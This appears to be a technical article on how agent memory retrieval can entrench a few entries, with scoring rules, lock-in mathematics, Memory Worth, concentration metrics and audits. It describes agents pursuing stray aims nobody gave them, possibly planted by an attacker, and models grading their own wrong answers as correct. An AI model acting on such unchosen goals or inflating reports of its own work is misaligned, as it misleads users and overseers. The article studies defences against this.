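# Keeping an AI agent's memory from entrenching itself: diverse retrieval, capped boosts, decay, random retrieval and audits

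## How agent memory works and how retrieval can reinforce itself

An AI agent is a language model that software runs over many steps to carry out a task. It reads an instruction, chooses an action such as running a search or editing a file, reads the result and chooses again. The model's weights usually stay fixed while it works, so information from one session is not available in the next unless it is saved. Agents built for long projects therefore keep notes, and the software adds a few of them to the model's input when the next task arrives.

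An agent's notes soon outgrow what the model can usefully read, so the software has to rank them, and many ranking rules favour notes it has retrieved before. This is often sensible, since a note that helped last week may well help today, but it also means that each retrieval makes a note more likely to be retrieved again. A few early notes can then take up most of the retrieval slots even if they are no longer useful, which is worse if one of them records a goal that nobody gave the agent. Designers can counter this by selecting more varied notes, limiting how much past retrieval counts, letting notes lose priority over time, retrieving some at random, and auditing the record of retrievals.

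### What an agent keeps, and where

*A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as an autonomous or semi-autonomous system that runs on a large general-purpose model, with perception, reasoning, planning, tool use and memory management added. Much of what surrounds the model is the harness, the software that runs the tools, stores and retrieves notes, and assembles the model's context, the text it reads at each step. The memory store is the collection of texts that the agent keeps outside the model and can use in later sessions. An entry is one stored text and its metadata, which includes its date, origin and access count (how many times the harness has retrieved it).

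*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides agent memory into three operations. Formation turns tool outputs, plans and feedback into candidate entries. Evolution merges duplicates, resolves contradictions and discards what seems useless. Retrieval picks the entries the model will see for the current task. As *The Retriever Should Remember* (2026) points out, a stored experience affects the agent only if it is retrieved at the right moment.

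Removing an agent's memory would avoid the problem, but the agent would complete far fewer tasks. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) cites a result from MemoryArena, a benchmark whose tasks span several sessions and depend on one another. When the experimenters replaced an agent that had active memory with one that relied only on a long context, task completion fell from over 80% to roughly 45%.

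Some agents load part of their memory automatically and retrieve the rest when they need it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts each session by loading CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions that people write for it, and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever is less, of MEMORY.md, an index that the model writes for itself. The model opens more detailed topic files only when it decides to. Letta is a platform that runs agents with long-term memory. Its documentation page *Archival memory* describes a similar division, in which "memory blocks" stay pinned in the context while archival memory sits in a database that the agent must search. The page suggests, for example, that a research assistant could use the database to store summaries of papers, tagged by topic and method.

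According to Letta, a pinned block may hold the agent's persona or its current objectives. An unwanted goal written there is in the model's context at every step and is not ranked for retrieval, so changing the retrieval rule will not remove it. Someone has to read the block and edit it.

### From text to a ranked list

To compare a task with thousands of entries, the harness needs a number for how well two texts match. It usually gets one from an embedding, which is a list of numbers (a vector) that a model computes from a text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree:

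cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors position by position and adds up the products. Dividing by the denominator removes the effect of their lengths. Vectors pointing the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. For example, the two-dimensional vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) score 0.6. The arithmetic is the same for real embeddings, which have far more dimensions.

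Relevance is how well an entry matches the current query, and most systems measure it with this cosine. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The harness embeds the query, computes its cosine with each entry's vector, multiplies that cosine by a weight between 0 and 1, and places the highest-scoring entries in the context along with the query. Conventional systems set every weight to 1, so the ranking depends only on similarity. This is top-k retrieval, where k is the number of entries retrieved.

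Two features of top-k retrieval cause trouble later. First, the entry ranked k + 1 contributes nothing, however narrowly it missed. Second, each entry is scored independently of the others, so three copies of the same thought can take three places on the list.

Similarity is also an imperfect measure of usefulness. Du gives the example of a user asking "Why did that crash?" The agent needs the crash log from two sessions ago, but the stored sentence most similar to the question may be something else. This is a reason to add other signals to the score.

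### A scoring rule that rewards retrieval

The best-known way of adding them comes from *Generative Agents* (2023), an experiment that filled a small simulated town with characters run by a language model. Each character had a store of timestamped observations, and the harness ranked them by a sum of three terms:

score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

Relevance is the cosine similarity between the entry and the current situation. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gives the entry when the harness creates it. Cleaning the room got a 2, and asking a crush out on a date got an 8. Recency is 0.995 raised to the number of game hours since the harness last retrieved the entry. The harness rescales each term to run from 0 to 1, and all three weights α were 1 in the experiment. The prompt includes the highest-ranked entries that fit in the context.

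Once the harness has retrieved an entry, its recency depends on the time since the last retrieval, and the date of writing no longer matters. Before rescaling, recency falls to 0.89 after a day without retrieval and to 0.43 after a week. One retrieval resets it to 1. The rule therefore contains an access boost, which is the part of an entry's score that grows because the harness retrieved the entry before, even though it keeps no access count. With equal weights and rescaled terms, being the most recently retrieved entry in the store adds as much to the score as being the most relevant one.

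The experiment ran on a 2023 version of ChatGPT, and the models have changed beyond recognition since then. The scoring rule has lasted much better: according to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memories still use it. A two-term relative appears in LangChain's *Time-weighted integration*, a documentation page for a widely used toolkit for building agents:

score = (1 − decay rate)^(hours passed) + relevance

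Here too the hours run from the last access, so frequently accessed objects stay "fresh" and score higher, according to the LangChain documentation. At a decay rate of 0.005, which matches the simulated town's factor of 0.995, an entry not accessed for a week needs a relevance score more than 0.57 higher to outrank one the harness has just retrieved.

Some newer designs reward entries for being used rather than for being retrieved. In *MemArchitect* (2026), a component checks after each answer which entries contributed to it. The system then raises its estimate of their usefulness and resets their forgetting curves, the schedules on which it lets entries fade. This targets the reward better, but only retrieved entries can receive it.

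### The loop

Du writes one step of an agent's life as two equations:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

First, the model π chooses an action a based on the current input x, what retrieval R returns from the memory M, and its active goals g. Then an update U produces the next state of the memory from the old one, the input, the action, the feedback o from the environment and any reward-like signal r. Because the action depends on the memory and the next memory depends on the action, an error in one can spread to the other. Du warns that one bad write can pollute the memory for many steps.

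A research assistant that helps a team plan its studies might have a memory entry with the advice that projects should give more room to a certain topic. When a user asks for an outline in words close to the entry's, the harness retrieves the entry, and the model gives the topic its own section. The harness then raises the entry's score, either because it retrieved the entry or because the outline used it. At the end of the session, the agent writes a note about what it did, which mentions the topic again in much the same words. When the next request for an outline comes in, the original entry has a higher score than before and a near-copy beside it.

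The design in *Generative Agents* included the last of those steps, in which retrieved text is turned into new text. Whenever the importance ratings of recent events totalled more than 150, the model generated three questions about the 100 latest entries. The harness used these questions as queries, and the model drew general insights from the retrieved entries. These insights, called reflections, were stored as new entries that could be retrieved like any observation and used to form further reflections. The process ran two or three times per simulated day. It made the characters more coherent, and it also stored condensed versions of whatever retrieval favoured.

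*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) describes how a stored score works as a reward signal once it affects which memories the agent selects, trusts or imitates. The agent's behaviour then changes without training. The model's weights stay frozen, so a test of the model alone, with an empty memory store, would show no change.

### Lock-in and stray aims

Lock-in occurs when the entries an agent keeps retrieving depend more on its early retrievals than on which entries are useful now. *MEMOIR* (Anand, Raj and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for a loop in its own system. The system raises an entry's importance after the entry has helped with an answer, so entries that the harness has already retrieved get more chances to gain credit.

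Early entries have several advantages that don't depend on their quality. They face little competition while the store is small. If the store holds five entries and each query returns three, every entry is retrieved often, almost regardless of merit. By the time a better entry is added, the old one has a high access count or a recent access date, and the new one may have neither. Notes the agent wrote in the meantime, with the early entry in its context, tend to repeat that entry's content. The harness can measure an entry's usefulness only by retrieving it, so the usefulness of a good entry that starts just below the retrieval cutoff may never be measured.

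Feedback does not always cause lock-in. *When to Forget* (2026) reports a test in which entries lost score when they led to failures, and retrieval did not collapse onto a few entries in 10,000 episodes. This correction works only if the system can detect the failures, which is one reason to treat goals separately from facts.

A stray aim is a goal recorded in memory that neither the user nor the operator asked for and that later sessions may take up. An attacker can plant one, but an agent may also create one itself by recording its own passing suggestion as a decision or by mistaking one user's wish for a standing policy. A wrong fact, such as an outdated file path, tends to cause an error sooner or later, but an agent following a stray aim can do competent work toward a goal nobody chose. A scoring rule based only on whether the work succeeded will then credit the entry that contains the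 stray aim.

In the simulated town, one recorded intention shaped what several characters did. The researchers gave Isabella, a café owner, the intent to hold a Valentine's Day party. She invited customers and friends as she met them, spent the afternoon before decorating, and got a regular customer to help, who also invited the man she had a crush on. Five characters turned up at the right hour. The researchers wanted this party, but the scoring rule considers only relevance, importance and recency, so an unwelcome plan with the same values would have ranked just as high.

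### Six entries and three places

A small example helps compare the countermeasures. The research assistant described above has six stored entries relevant to the current query, and the harness retrieves k = 3 of them. Entries A1, A2 and A3 restate the same unintended aim of steering projects toward a topic nobody chose. Entries B, C and D are useful notes on different matters.

| Entry | Content | Relevance |
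|---|---|---|
| A1 | stray aim | 0.82 |
| A2 | stray aim, reworded | 0.80 |
| A3 | stray aim, reworded again | 0.79 |
| B | useful note | 0.76 |
| C | useful note | 0.70 |
| D | useful note | 0.60 |

The three A entries have a cosine similarity of 0.95 with one another and of 0.40 with B. Every other pair has 0.30. (The numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic short. Relevance here is a score between 0 and 1 such as a separate ranking model might give, since no single query vector could have exactly these cosines with all six entries.)

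Plain top-3 retrieval returns A1, A2 and A3. The model gets one idea three times and none of the useful notes, although B missed the cut by only 0.03. This happens even before any access boost is applied, because top-k retrieval does not check whether A2 and A3 add anything to A1.

Suppose the harness adds 0.05 to the score of each entry it retrieves. After one such query, A3 scores 0.84 and leads B by 0.08; after two, it leads by 0.13. At the start, a slightly different request could have retrieved B, but each repetition makes that less likely, and the agent may have written an A4 in the meantime. The store therefore has two faults, redundant entries and scores that rise with each retrieval, and fixing one can leave the other in place.

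### Measuring the cost

Any remedy that pushes A3 out of the context can, in another store, push out the one note that the agent needed, so designers have to check how a countermeasure affects ordinary usefulness. Two benchmarks can be used for most of these checks, and both label the passages that contain the evidence. *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced LoCoMo, a set of questions about generated conversations that average 600 turns and 16,000 tokens (word fragments) over up to 32 sessions. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has 500 questions about chat histories of roughly 115,000 or 1.5 million tokens, which test whether an assistant can extract facts, combine information from different sessions, reason about time, keep up with changed facts and admit that it does not know.

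With the labels, researchers can score retrieval separately from the final answer. Evidence recall@5, for example, is the share of the labelled passages that appear among the top five entries. As Anand and colleagues explain, LoCoMo puts many questions to the same store, so an access boost has time to build up and could lead to lock-in. LongMemEval gives each question a fresh store in which every access count is zero, so a feedback loop cannot form. Neither benchmark was designed to test for stray aims, so a good score is evidence only of usefulness.

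### Where the countermeasures act

The countermeasures apply at different points between the store and the model's context, and a designer can combine them. Anand and colleagues' scoring formula already includes a redundancy penalty, an importance value capped at 1, and a bonus for entries the harness has rarely retrieved.

Maximal marginal relevance (MMR), the standard method for varied selection, acts after scoring. The harness fills the k places one at a time and marks down entries that resemble those already chosen. A cap on the access boost acts within the score and keeps a long retrieval history from outweighing relevance. Decay lowers an entry's score or removes the entry from the store over time. Random retrieval and exploration bonuses act at the cut, giving some places to entries that the current ranking would leave out so that the harness can learn how useful they are. Audits use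 the retrieval records to measure retrieval concentration, which is how unevenly retrievals are spread over the entries, and to show a reviewer which entries the agent retrieves repeatedly.

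## When the feedback locks in and when it corrects itself

In the six-entry example, every retrieval raised an entry's score and nothing lowered it, so the A entries' lead could only grow. Whether this happens in a real store depends on how steeply scores rise with past retrievals and whether a bad result can lower them. Mathematicians and economists worked out the effect of steepness long before there were agents with memory. Experiments with agents have produced mixed evidence on whether bad results correct the scores.

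### Retrieval as a lottery

The simplest model of the loop treats past retrievals as lottery tickets. If entry i has access count nᵢ, the chance that the harness retrieves it next is

P(i) = nᵢ^g / (n₁^g + n₂^g + … )

The power g is the strength of the feedback, and at g = 0 past retrievals don't matter. The draw is random because nobody knows which request will come next. In *Balls and Bins Models with Feedback*, Drinea, Frieze and Mitzenmacher analysed this rule for balls thrown into bins, motivated by companies competing for customers.

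Suppose the harness has retrieved entry A six times and entry B three times, so A has 67% of the retrievals. At g = 0.5, A has a 59% chance of being retrieved next, which is below its current share, so its share tends to shrink. At g = 1, the chance is 67%, so its share stays the same on average. At g = 2, the chance is 36/45, or 80%, so its share tends to grow.

In the long run this gives three regimes:

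- When g is below 1, the shares even out, whatever the starting counts.
- When g equals 1, the shares settle, but early luck fixes the level. If two entries start with one retrieval each, every final split is equally likely, so in one store out of five the loser ends up with less than 10%.
- When g is above 1, one entry takes nearly everything. Mitzenmacher, Oliveira and Spencer (2004) describe the two-bin case as a monopoly, in which one bin gets every ball after some point.

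To follow the typical path, Drinea and colleagues replace the random draws with the equation dy/dx = y^g / x^g, where x and y are the two counts. If one entry starts with 100 retrievals and the other with 200, the equation gives the smaller one these shares of the total:

| g | After 10,000 retrievals | After 1,000,000 retrievals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47% | 50% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 1.5 | 6% | 0.1% |
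| 2 | 2% | 0.02% |

At g = 2 the smaller entry gets about a hundred more retrievals, however long the agent runs, and stalls near a count of 200. The approximation predicts a count of 196 after 10,000 retrievals, close to the exact average of just above 197 that Drinea and colleagues calculated.

The number of past retrievals matters as much as g. If two entries start with one retrieval each and g = 2, there is a 54% chance that whichever wins the first draw also wins every later one. After 1,000 retrievals, there is an 86% chance that one entry has five or fewer. If both start with 1,000 retrievals instead, the range of outcomes is much wider, even after a million retrievals. Weak feedback also acts slowly. At g = 1.1, if the entries start with one retrieval each, there is still a more than 20% chance after a million retrievals that neither has over 80% of the total. A strong boost does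 its damage early, when an agent's store is almost empty.

The two-entry results also hold for stores with thousands of entries. If we count only the retrievals that go to one of two given entries, the chance for each follows the same rule with the same g, so every pair behaves like a two-entry store.

Real scoring rules don't contain a g, but some are equivalent to one. Suppose the harness scores each entry as relevance + β · ln(n) and selects by softmax, which makes an entry's chance proportional to e^(score/T). The temperature T sets how strictly the harness favours high scores, and a low T is strict. An entry's chance is then proportional to

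e^(relevance/T) · n^(β/T)

so g = β/T. The same boost can be harmless in a harness that selects loosely and cause lock-in in one that selects strictly. A boost that adds a fixed amount per retrieval, like the 0.05 in the example, eventually outgrows any power of n.

Under the formula, when g is below 1, the more relevant entry eventually gets more retrievals, even if it starts behind. At g = 0.5, an entry whose relevance makes it 1.2 times as likely as another to be chosen at equal counts ends up with 1.44 times as many retrievals. At g = 2, an entry that would be twice as likely as another to be chosen at equal counts has only an 18% chance of the next retrieval if it has been retrieved once and the other three times.

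### Different requests, different contests

Unlike the lottery, which has a single prize, an agent's memory has a separate contest for each topic, with its own early luck. If an agent gets requests about travel bookings and database errors, an entry that dominates the first topic may never be retrieved for the second. A store can therefore look healthy overall even though a different entry has locked in on each topic, or look concentrated merely because most requests concern one topic.

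The economics paper *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models a similar contest between two technologies that improve as more people adopt them. Half of the buyers prefer one and half prefer the other, and they arrive in random order. While adoption is roughly even, each buyer chooses the technology they prefer. Once one technology is far enough ahead, its improvements outweigh the other group's preference, so everybody chooses it and its lead can only grow. The difference in adoption therefore follows a random walk until it reaches one of two barriers, one for each technology.

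Entries fit the same model if requests take the place of buyers. Say that half of the requests favour entry A by 0.20 in relevance and half favour B by 0.20, that the harness retrieves one entry per request, and that each retrieval adds 0.05 to the entry's score. The boost outweighs the relevance gap when one entry's lead exceeds

0.20 / 0.05 = 4 retrievals

A random walk with equal steps reaches a lead of five after 25 requests on average. From then on, the harness answers both kinds of request with the same entry. A relevance gap of 0.50 only delays this to about 121 requests. A difference in topic therefore protects entries from each other only while the boost is smaller than the relevance gap between topics. Arthur noted a similar exception for technologies, which can share the market if the gains from adoption level off. Capping the access boost can likewise keep both entries in use.

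Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, argues that a locked-in outcome need not be efficient, that an observer who knew all the preferences could not have predicted it, and that ordinary taxes or subsidies do not easily change it. Similarly, a small correction to a dominant entry's score in a memory store will usually achieve nothing. Arthur also thought that the most common case was a choice that had been right when people made it. Christopher Sholes arranged the QWERTY keyboard so that the typing bars of an 1870s machine would not jam, and typists kept the layout after the problem had gone. Many entries in a memory store were probably also right when written and kept after the reason for them had gone. Ermoliev, Arthur and Kaniovski (1987), in *Path-dependent processes and the emergence of macro-structure*, studied a wider class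 of urn models, where the chance of the next draw depends on the present shares through a non-linear function. They found that such systems often have several possible end states, and that early random fluctuations select one.

The retrieval log alone can't establish lock-in, since a few entries may dominate simply because they are the best. A record of how the retrieval counts grew over time isn't enough either. *Inferring cumulative advantage from longitudinal records* (2023) proves that for any model in which talent explains success, there is a model of accumulated advantage that predicts the same histories, and vice versa. To tell the two apart, someone has to intervene, for instance by retrieving a neglected entry and seeing how well it does.

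### When retrieval changes what people want

Relevance is fixed in these models, but in recommender systems, which choose videos or products for people, the feedback can also change the preference the system is trying to predict. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, modelled a user whose interest in an item changes each time the item is shown, depending on whether the user clicks. They call the interest degenerate if it drifts without limit. It is weakly degenerate if it keeps reaching new extremes but may come back in between, and strongly degenerate if it drifts away and does not come back.

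The conditions are mild. Weak degeneracy occurs if there is a threshold above which interest always has a chance of rising further and below which it always has a chance of falling further, plus a technical continuity condition. The degeneracy becomes strong if each step is bounded in size and, far from the middle, the average outward step stays above some constant.

The simulated recommender showed five items at a time for 5,000 steps, and the results are averages over 30 runs. Under four of the five selection rules, the recommendations quickly narrowed to the five items with the strongest positive reinforcement. Random selection avoided this, but the user's interests still degenerated slowly. Surprisingly, a recommender that knew the user's current interests exactly caused faster degeneration than two standard algorithms that learn from clicks and keep trying uncertain items. Accurate predictions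 select the items most likely to get another click, and each click strengthens the user's interest in them, so more accurate relevance scores do not fix this kind of loop.

Random exploration usually slows the process, but it can also speed it up by helping the system discover which items reinforce themselves most. If interests behave as the model assumes, the only sure way to prevent this is to limit how often each item appears, which requires a supply of new items that grows at least in proportion to time.

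The study modelled its users with equations, so it shows what such behaviour would lead to but not how common it is. Although an agent's model has no interests that drift on their own, the feedback loop can change the agent's queries as well as the scores, because the agent writes its searches after reading what the harness retrieved.

### Agents copy what they retrieve

This feedback has little effect unless agents follow the entries in their context. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely they do so in three agents: EHRAgent, which writes code to answer questions about health records; AgentDriver, which plans a car's path; and CIC-IoT Agent, which identifies attacks on networks of connected devices. Each agent stores past tasks with its own outputs and retrieves one to four of these records as examples.

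For every task, the researchers compared the new request with the retrieved one and the new output with the retrieved output. The outputs were more alike when the requests were more alike, a pattern they call experience-following. It appeared in all three agents, which mostly ran on GPT-4o-mini, and again with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. These models date from 2024, and a stronger model may reject a bad example more often.

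Copying is useful when the examples are good. AgentDriver succeeded on 32% of cases when it stored everything it did, 41% with a fixed set of correct examples, and 51% when it stored only outputs that came close to the known right answer. EHRAgent succeeded on 13%, 17% and 39% of cases under the same three conditions.

To test whether old errors were causing new ones, Xiong and colleagues reran AgentDriver with the same retrieved cases but replaced the agent's stored outputs with correct ones. The two versions performed differently from the start. When the agent stored everything, or let a language model decide what to store, the gap widened during the run because each flawed output became an example for later tasks. With strict selection, the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own outputs than with the correct ones.

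### A score that failures can lower

An access count can't go down. *When to Forget* proposes a score that can, called Memory Worth. For each entry, the harness keeps two counters, one for successes and one for failures in the episodes where it retrieved the entry:

MW = successes / (successes + failures)

An entry without a record starts at 0.5. The harness can also weight each episode by how much influence it attributes to the entry. An entry with eight successes and two failures has a Memory Worth of 0.80. If the next episode fails, the entry's access count rises from 10 to 11, but its Memory Worth falls to 0.73. Frequent retrieval makes the estimate more precise without pushing it upward.

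The paper proves that an entry's Memory Worth converges to the success rate of the episodes in which the harness retrieves it. The proof assumes that every entry always has some minimum chance of retrieval, and that the choice of entries carries no hidden information about the outcome. A harness that retrieves by Memory Worth may break both assumptions, so the paper's author, Simsek, simulated one. The simulated harness had 100 entries with known usefulness between 0 and 1, and retrieved eight per episode using a softmax that favoured high Memory Worth. An episode's chance of success was the average usefulness of the eight, plus some noise.

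After 10,000 episodes, averaged over 20 random seeds, the ranking by Memory Worth had a correlation of 0.895 to 0.899 with the true ranking, compared with 0.890 for purely random retrieval. The result held even without forced exploration. Memories that gained a high score by luck were retrieved more often, so they failed more often and their scores fell.

This is good evidence that the mechanism works, but the feedback in the test was weak. Since each memory was one of eight, even a perfect one raised the chance of success only from about 50% to 56%, and a useless one lowered it to about 44%. Once the estimates had settled, the scores were so close that the softmax was at most about one and a half times as likely to pick the best memory as the worst. A harness that always takes the top few memories would be a much harder test of the correction.

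A smaller test used real sentences and ordinary embedding retrieval, scoring each memory as 0.6 · similarity + 0.4 · Memory Worth. One stored fact about Czechoslovakia was correct for the first 100 episodes and outdated after that. Its Memory Worth fell from about 0.97 to 0.40 by roughly episode 500, and to 0.17 by episode 3,000.

The score can also mislead, and a memory that helps with hard tasks can lose its place because those tasks usually fail. In another simulation, 30 specialist memories were highly useful but came up only on hard tasks. Their Memory Worth was so low that the overall ranking had a correlation of −0.33 with true usefulness. Comparing memories only on hard tasks raised the correlation to 0.14, still far below 0.89.

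### A score the agent gives itself

In each of these simulations, the program that ran the test decided whether an episode had succeeded. A deployed agent often has no such outside check and grades its own work. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* describes a problem this can cause, called the Echo Gap, in which the agent gives wrong entries grades that are too high and reuses the most overrated ones most often.

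The overrating is easy to find. The researchers let models answer factual questions and grade the answers without seeing the solutions. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 41% and GPT-5.4-mini 54%. (The researchers did not check all the banks in the same way, so the figures are not a ranking of the models.)

The paper's Theorem 1 separates two ways in which such a grade gives an entry influence. An entry's influence is its chance of retrieval multiplied by the trust the agent places in it once retrieved. With honest grades, right entries score 1 and wrong ones score 0. If the wrong entries' score is raised to b, their share of the total influence grows by a factor A = A_ret · A_tr, where A_ret is the growth due to retrieval and A_tr the growth due to trust.

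The retrieval factor applies when the harness selects by softmax over the scores:

A_ret = e^(b/T) · (W + R·e^(1/T)) / (W·e^(b/T) + R·e^(1/T)) ≤ e^(b/T)

For example, with 10 wrong entries, 90 right ones and T = 0.5, the wrong entries get 1.5% of retrievals if the agent grades every entry accurately. If it grades all the wrong entries as correct (b = 1), they get 10%, nearly seven times as much. Stricter selection can make this factor larger.

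The trust factor remains even if the harness ignores the scores and retrieves by similarity alone, so that A_ret = 1. If the model sees the grade next to the entry and relies more on entries with good grades, then

A_tr = τ(b) / τ(0) > 1

where τ is the weight the model gives to an entry with a particular grade. Removing the score from the ranking is therefore not enough while the model can still read it.

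The researchers tested the trust route on BIRD, a benchmark of 1,534 questions that an agent answers by writing database queries. For each question, the agent retrieved the four most similar past episodes, saw its own earlier grades and saved the new episode with a new grade. It answered 52.4% of the questions correctly without memory, 54.0% with self-graded memory and 56.9% with LUCID, the researchers' proposed correction.

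LUCID leaves the agent and its retrieval unchanged and only lowers the grades of suspicious episodes. It flags an episode if the query crashes, times out, gives different results when run twice, or returns nothing where the question expects an answer. It also flags an episode if the query filters on a name that isn't in the question, a sign that the agent copied the name from another episode. About 90% of the flagged episodes were wrong. LUCID scored 1.9 points higher than self-graded memory in one run and 3.9 points higher in the other.

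Self-graded memory was still better than none. The errors did not take over, and a second theorem explains why. The more wrong entries the agent trusts, the more mistakes it makes, and some of these mistakes get good grades and become trusted entries too. Using the rates measured on BIRD and starting from a clean store, the calculated share of trusted entries that are wrong rises from 0 to 28%, 39% and 43%, then levels off at 45%, close to the 42% observed. Without this feedback, it would have stopped at 28%. Under the theorem, an agent that relied more heavily on its memory could pass a point beyond which the wrong share climbs to 100%, but this agent was well short of it.

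### Credit for entries that did nothing

Even an accurate verdict on the outcome doesn't show which entry deserves the credit, because the harness retrieves several at once and usually gives them all the same reward. *RoMeRL* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting problem the Memory-Reward Trap. An entry is in the trap if retrieving it does not help, or even hurts, while the episodes in which it appears still go better than the same tasks would go without it.

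Suppose the agent succeeds on 60% of its tasks without a certain entry, and would succeed on 58% if the harness added the entry to every one of them. The harness, however, tends to retrieve it together with two excellent notes, and those episodes succeed 75% of the time. The entry looks like an asset and is a slight burden. Yang and colleagues show that more data does not remove the error. If v is the success rate the entry would really produce and Q̂ the rate observed over n retrievals, then

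average of (Q̂ − v)² = a² + σ²/n

where σ² is the variance of the rewards and a is the bias from the company the entry keeps, here 0.75 − 0.58 = 0.17. The second term shrinks as n grows, and a² stays. *When to Forget* found the same weakness in Memory Worth, which cannot separate two entries that the harness always retrieves together.

Encouraging exploration alone slightly worsened results in the RoMeRL paper's test, which filled 10% of an agent's initial memory with noise and ran ten rounds of operating-system tasks. With a bonus for rarely retrieved entries, noisy entries received 7.2 undeserved rewards on average instead of 3.7, and the success rate fell from 79.2% to 78.4%. RoMeRL, the paper's own design, reached 82.0%. It keeps at most four episodes per task, such as the most efficient success and the latest failure, and replaces them as better or newer ones arrive. As a result, fewer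 entries share the same feedback, and a useless one has less time to collect credit.

### Where the failures come from

Whether a feedback loop corrects itself depends on whether the score includes failures reported by a source independent of the agent. An access count doesn't record failures, so only the steepness of the boost determines whether the loop locks in. A self-grade includes only the failures that the agent recognises. In the Memory Worth simulations, every failure counted, and bad entries lost their rank.

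Xiong and colleagues came close to testing this directly. They applied one deletion rule, which removes an entry after several retrievals if the tasks it served went badly on average, with two different judges. One judge was a language model. The other compared the output with the right answer, as a stand-in for careful human review. The same judge also decided which new entries to store. The table gives each agent's success rate without and with deletion:

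| Agent | Language model as judge | Comparison with the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent | 31.4% → 32.0% | 38.9% → 42.7% |
| AgentDriver | 37.0% → 34.0% | 50.9% → 51.8% |
| CIC-IoT Agent | 60.7% → 53.1% | 63.3% → 67.7% |

Deleting entries helped all three agents when the correct answers guided the deletions. When a language model judged the entries instead, deletion hurt two of the agents, one badly, because the model also threw out good entries.

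The Echo Gap found that regrading by a more capable language model improved stored scores much less than checking them against outside evidence. It tested several graders on the factual answers of Claude Haiku 4.5, lowering the scores of entries that each grader doubted. Before correction, the scores had a correlation of 0.22 with the truth. The correlation was 0.32 after regrading by GPT-5.4, a model from a different company, and 0.21 after a majority vote of three GPT-5.4 models. With a checker that looked up outside evidence, it rose to 0.81. GPT-5.4 tended to be wrong about the same answers as Haiku, while the evidence checker's errors were almost unrelated to Haiku's.

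They also derived how much a grader can repair. Let V be the variance of the agent's grading errors, β the part of those errors that the grader repeats (between 0 and 1), and N the variance of the grader's other errors. The most that a correction can remove is

(1 − β)² · V² / ((1 − β)² · V + N)

If β = 1, this is zero, however capable the grader is otherwise. The source therefore has to make independent errors, and a second model trained on much the same text may not. Test results, database output and documents are better candidates.

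Independent feedback is not enough, as the specialist memories and the Memory-Reward Trap show. The harness still has to compare similar tasks with each other and vary which entries it retrieves together. Tests and query results also cannot reveal that an agent is pursuing the wrong goal, because they do not show whether anyone wanted the work done.

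## Measuring how concentrated retrieval is

When a memory store becomes entrenched, a few entries collect most of the retrievals. The access counts show this even if nobody has noticed anything odd in the agent's work. Several statistics summarize these counts in a single number, though each loses some information. Most come from the study of incomes and market shares.

The results depend on what the harness counts as a retrieval. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a memory system for teams of agents that selects up to three candidate memories for each agent's task but puts at most one in the context. Only that one should count, because the others can't influence the agent. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes a Python agent framework that distinguishes memories the harness shows the agent automatically from memories the agent looks up. Only a lookup gives a memory an access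 boost. Counting the two separately would show whether the harness's choices or the agent's searches are causing the concentration.

### Ten entries and a hundred retrievals

Suppose a store holds ten entries and its log records 100 retrievals, split among the entries 46, 20, 10, 8, 6, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0.

The **Gini coefficient** measures how far the counts are from equal. With the counts sorted from smallest to largest, x₁ to xₙ,

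G = 2 · (1·x₁ + 2·x₂ + … + n·xₙ) / (n · total) − (n + 1) / n

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all counts are equal and approaches 1 when one entry in a large store receives every retrieval. Here the sum in brackets is 852, so G = 1,704/1,000 − 1.1 = 0.604. Very different patterns can give nearly the same value. If four entries had 25 retrievals each and six had none, the Gini would be 0.600, although no single entry would dominate.

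The **top-10% share** is the fraction of retrievals that go to the most retrieved tenth of the entries. If the most retrieved entry in a store of ten gets 46% of retrievals, the share is 46%. This is the easiest figure to explain, but it doesn't show how retrievals are divided within the top tenth. In a store of 1,000 entries, the top tenth could be 100 notes retrieved equally often, or one note retrieved far more than the other 99.

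The **Herfindahl index** adds up the squared shares:

H = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²

where pᵢ is entry i's share of the retrievals. For the example, 0.46² + 0.20² + … = 0.275. This is the chance that two retrievals drawn at random from the log, with replacement, are of the same entry. Its inverse, 1/H = 3.6, is the effective number of entries, meaning that 3.6 equally popular entries would give the same index. Squaring makes the large shares count most. The five least retrieved entries together contribute only 0.003, so the index hardly reflects how their ten retrievals are divided. Even if one of the five had all ten, it would rise by only 0.007.

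**Entropy** gives more weight to small shares:

E = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ)

An entry with no retrievals adds nothing to the entropy. The example has an entropy of 1.64, while equal shares would give the maximum, ln 10 = 2.30. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives another effective number, here 5.1. People call both this figure and the inverse Herfindahl index the "effective number", so anyone reporting one should specify which they used.

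The **share of entries never retrieved** is 10% in the example. It is the best simple sign of neglect, but it doesn't measure how unevenly retrievals are spread across the other entries, and it counts an entry written yesterday the same as one that has gone unretrieved for a year.

Finally, **skewness** is the average cubed distance from the mean count, divided by the cube of the standard deviation:

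S = average of (xᵢ − mean)³ / (standard deviation)³

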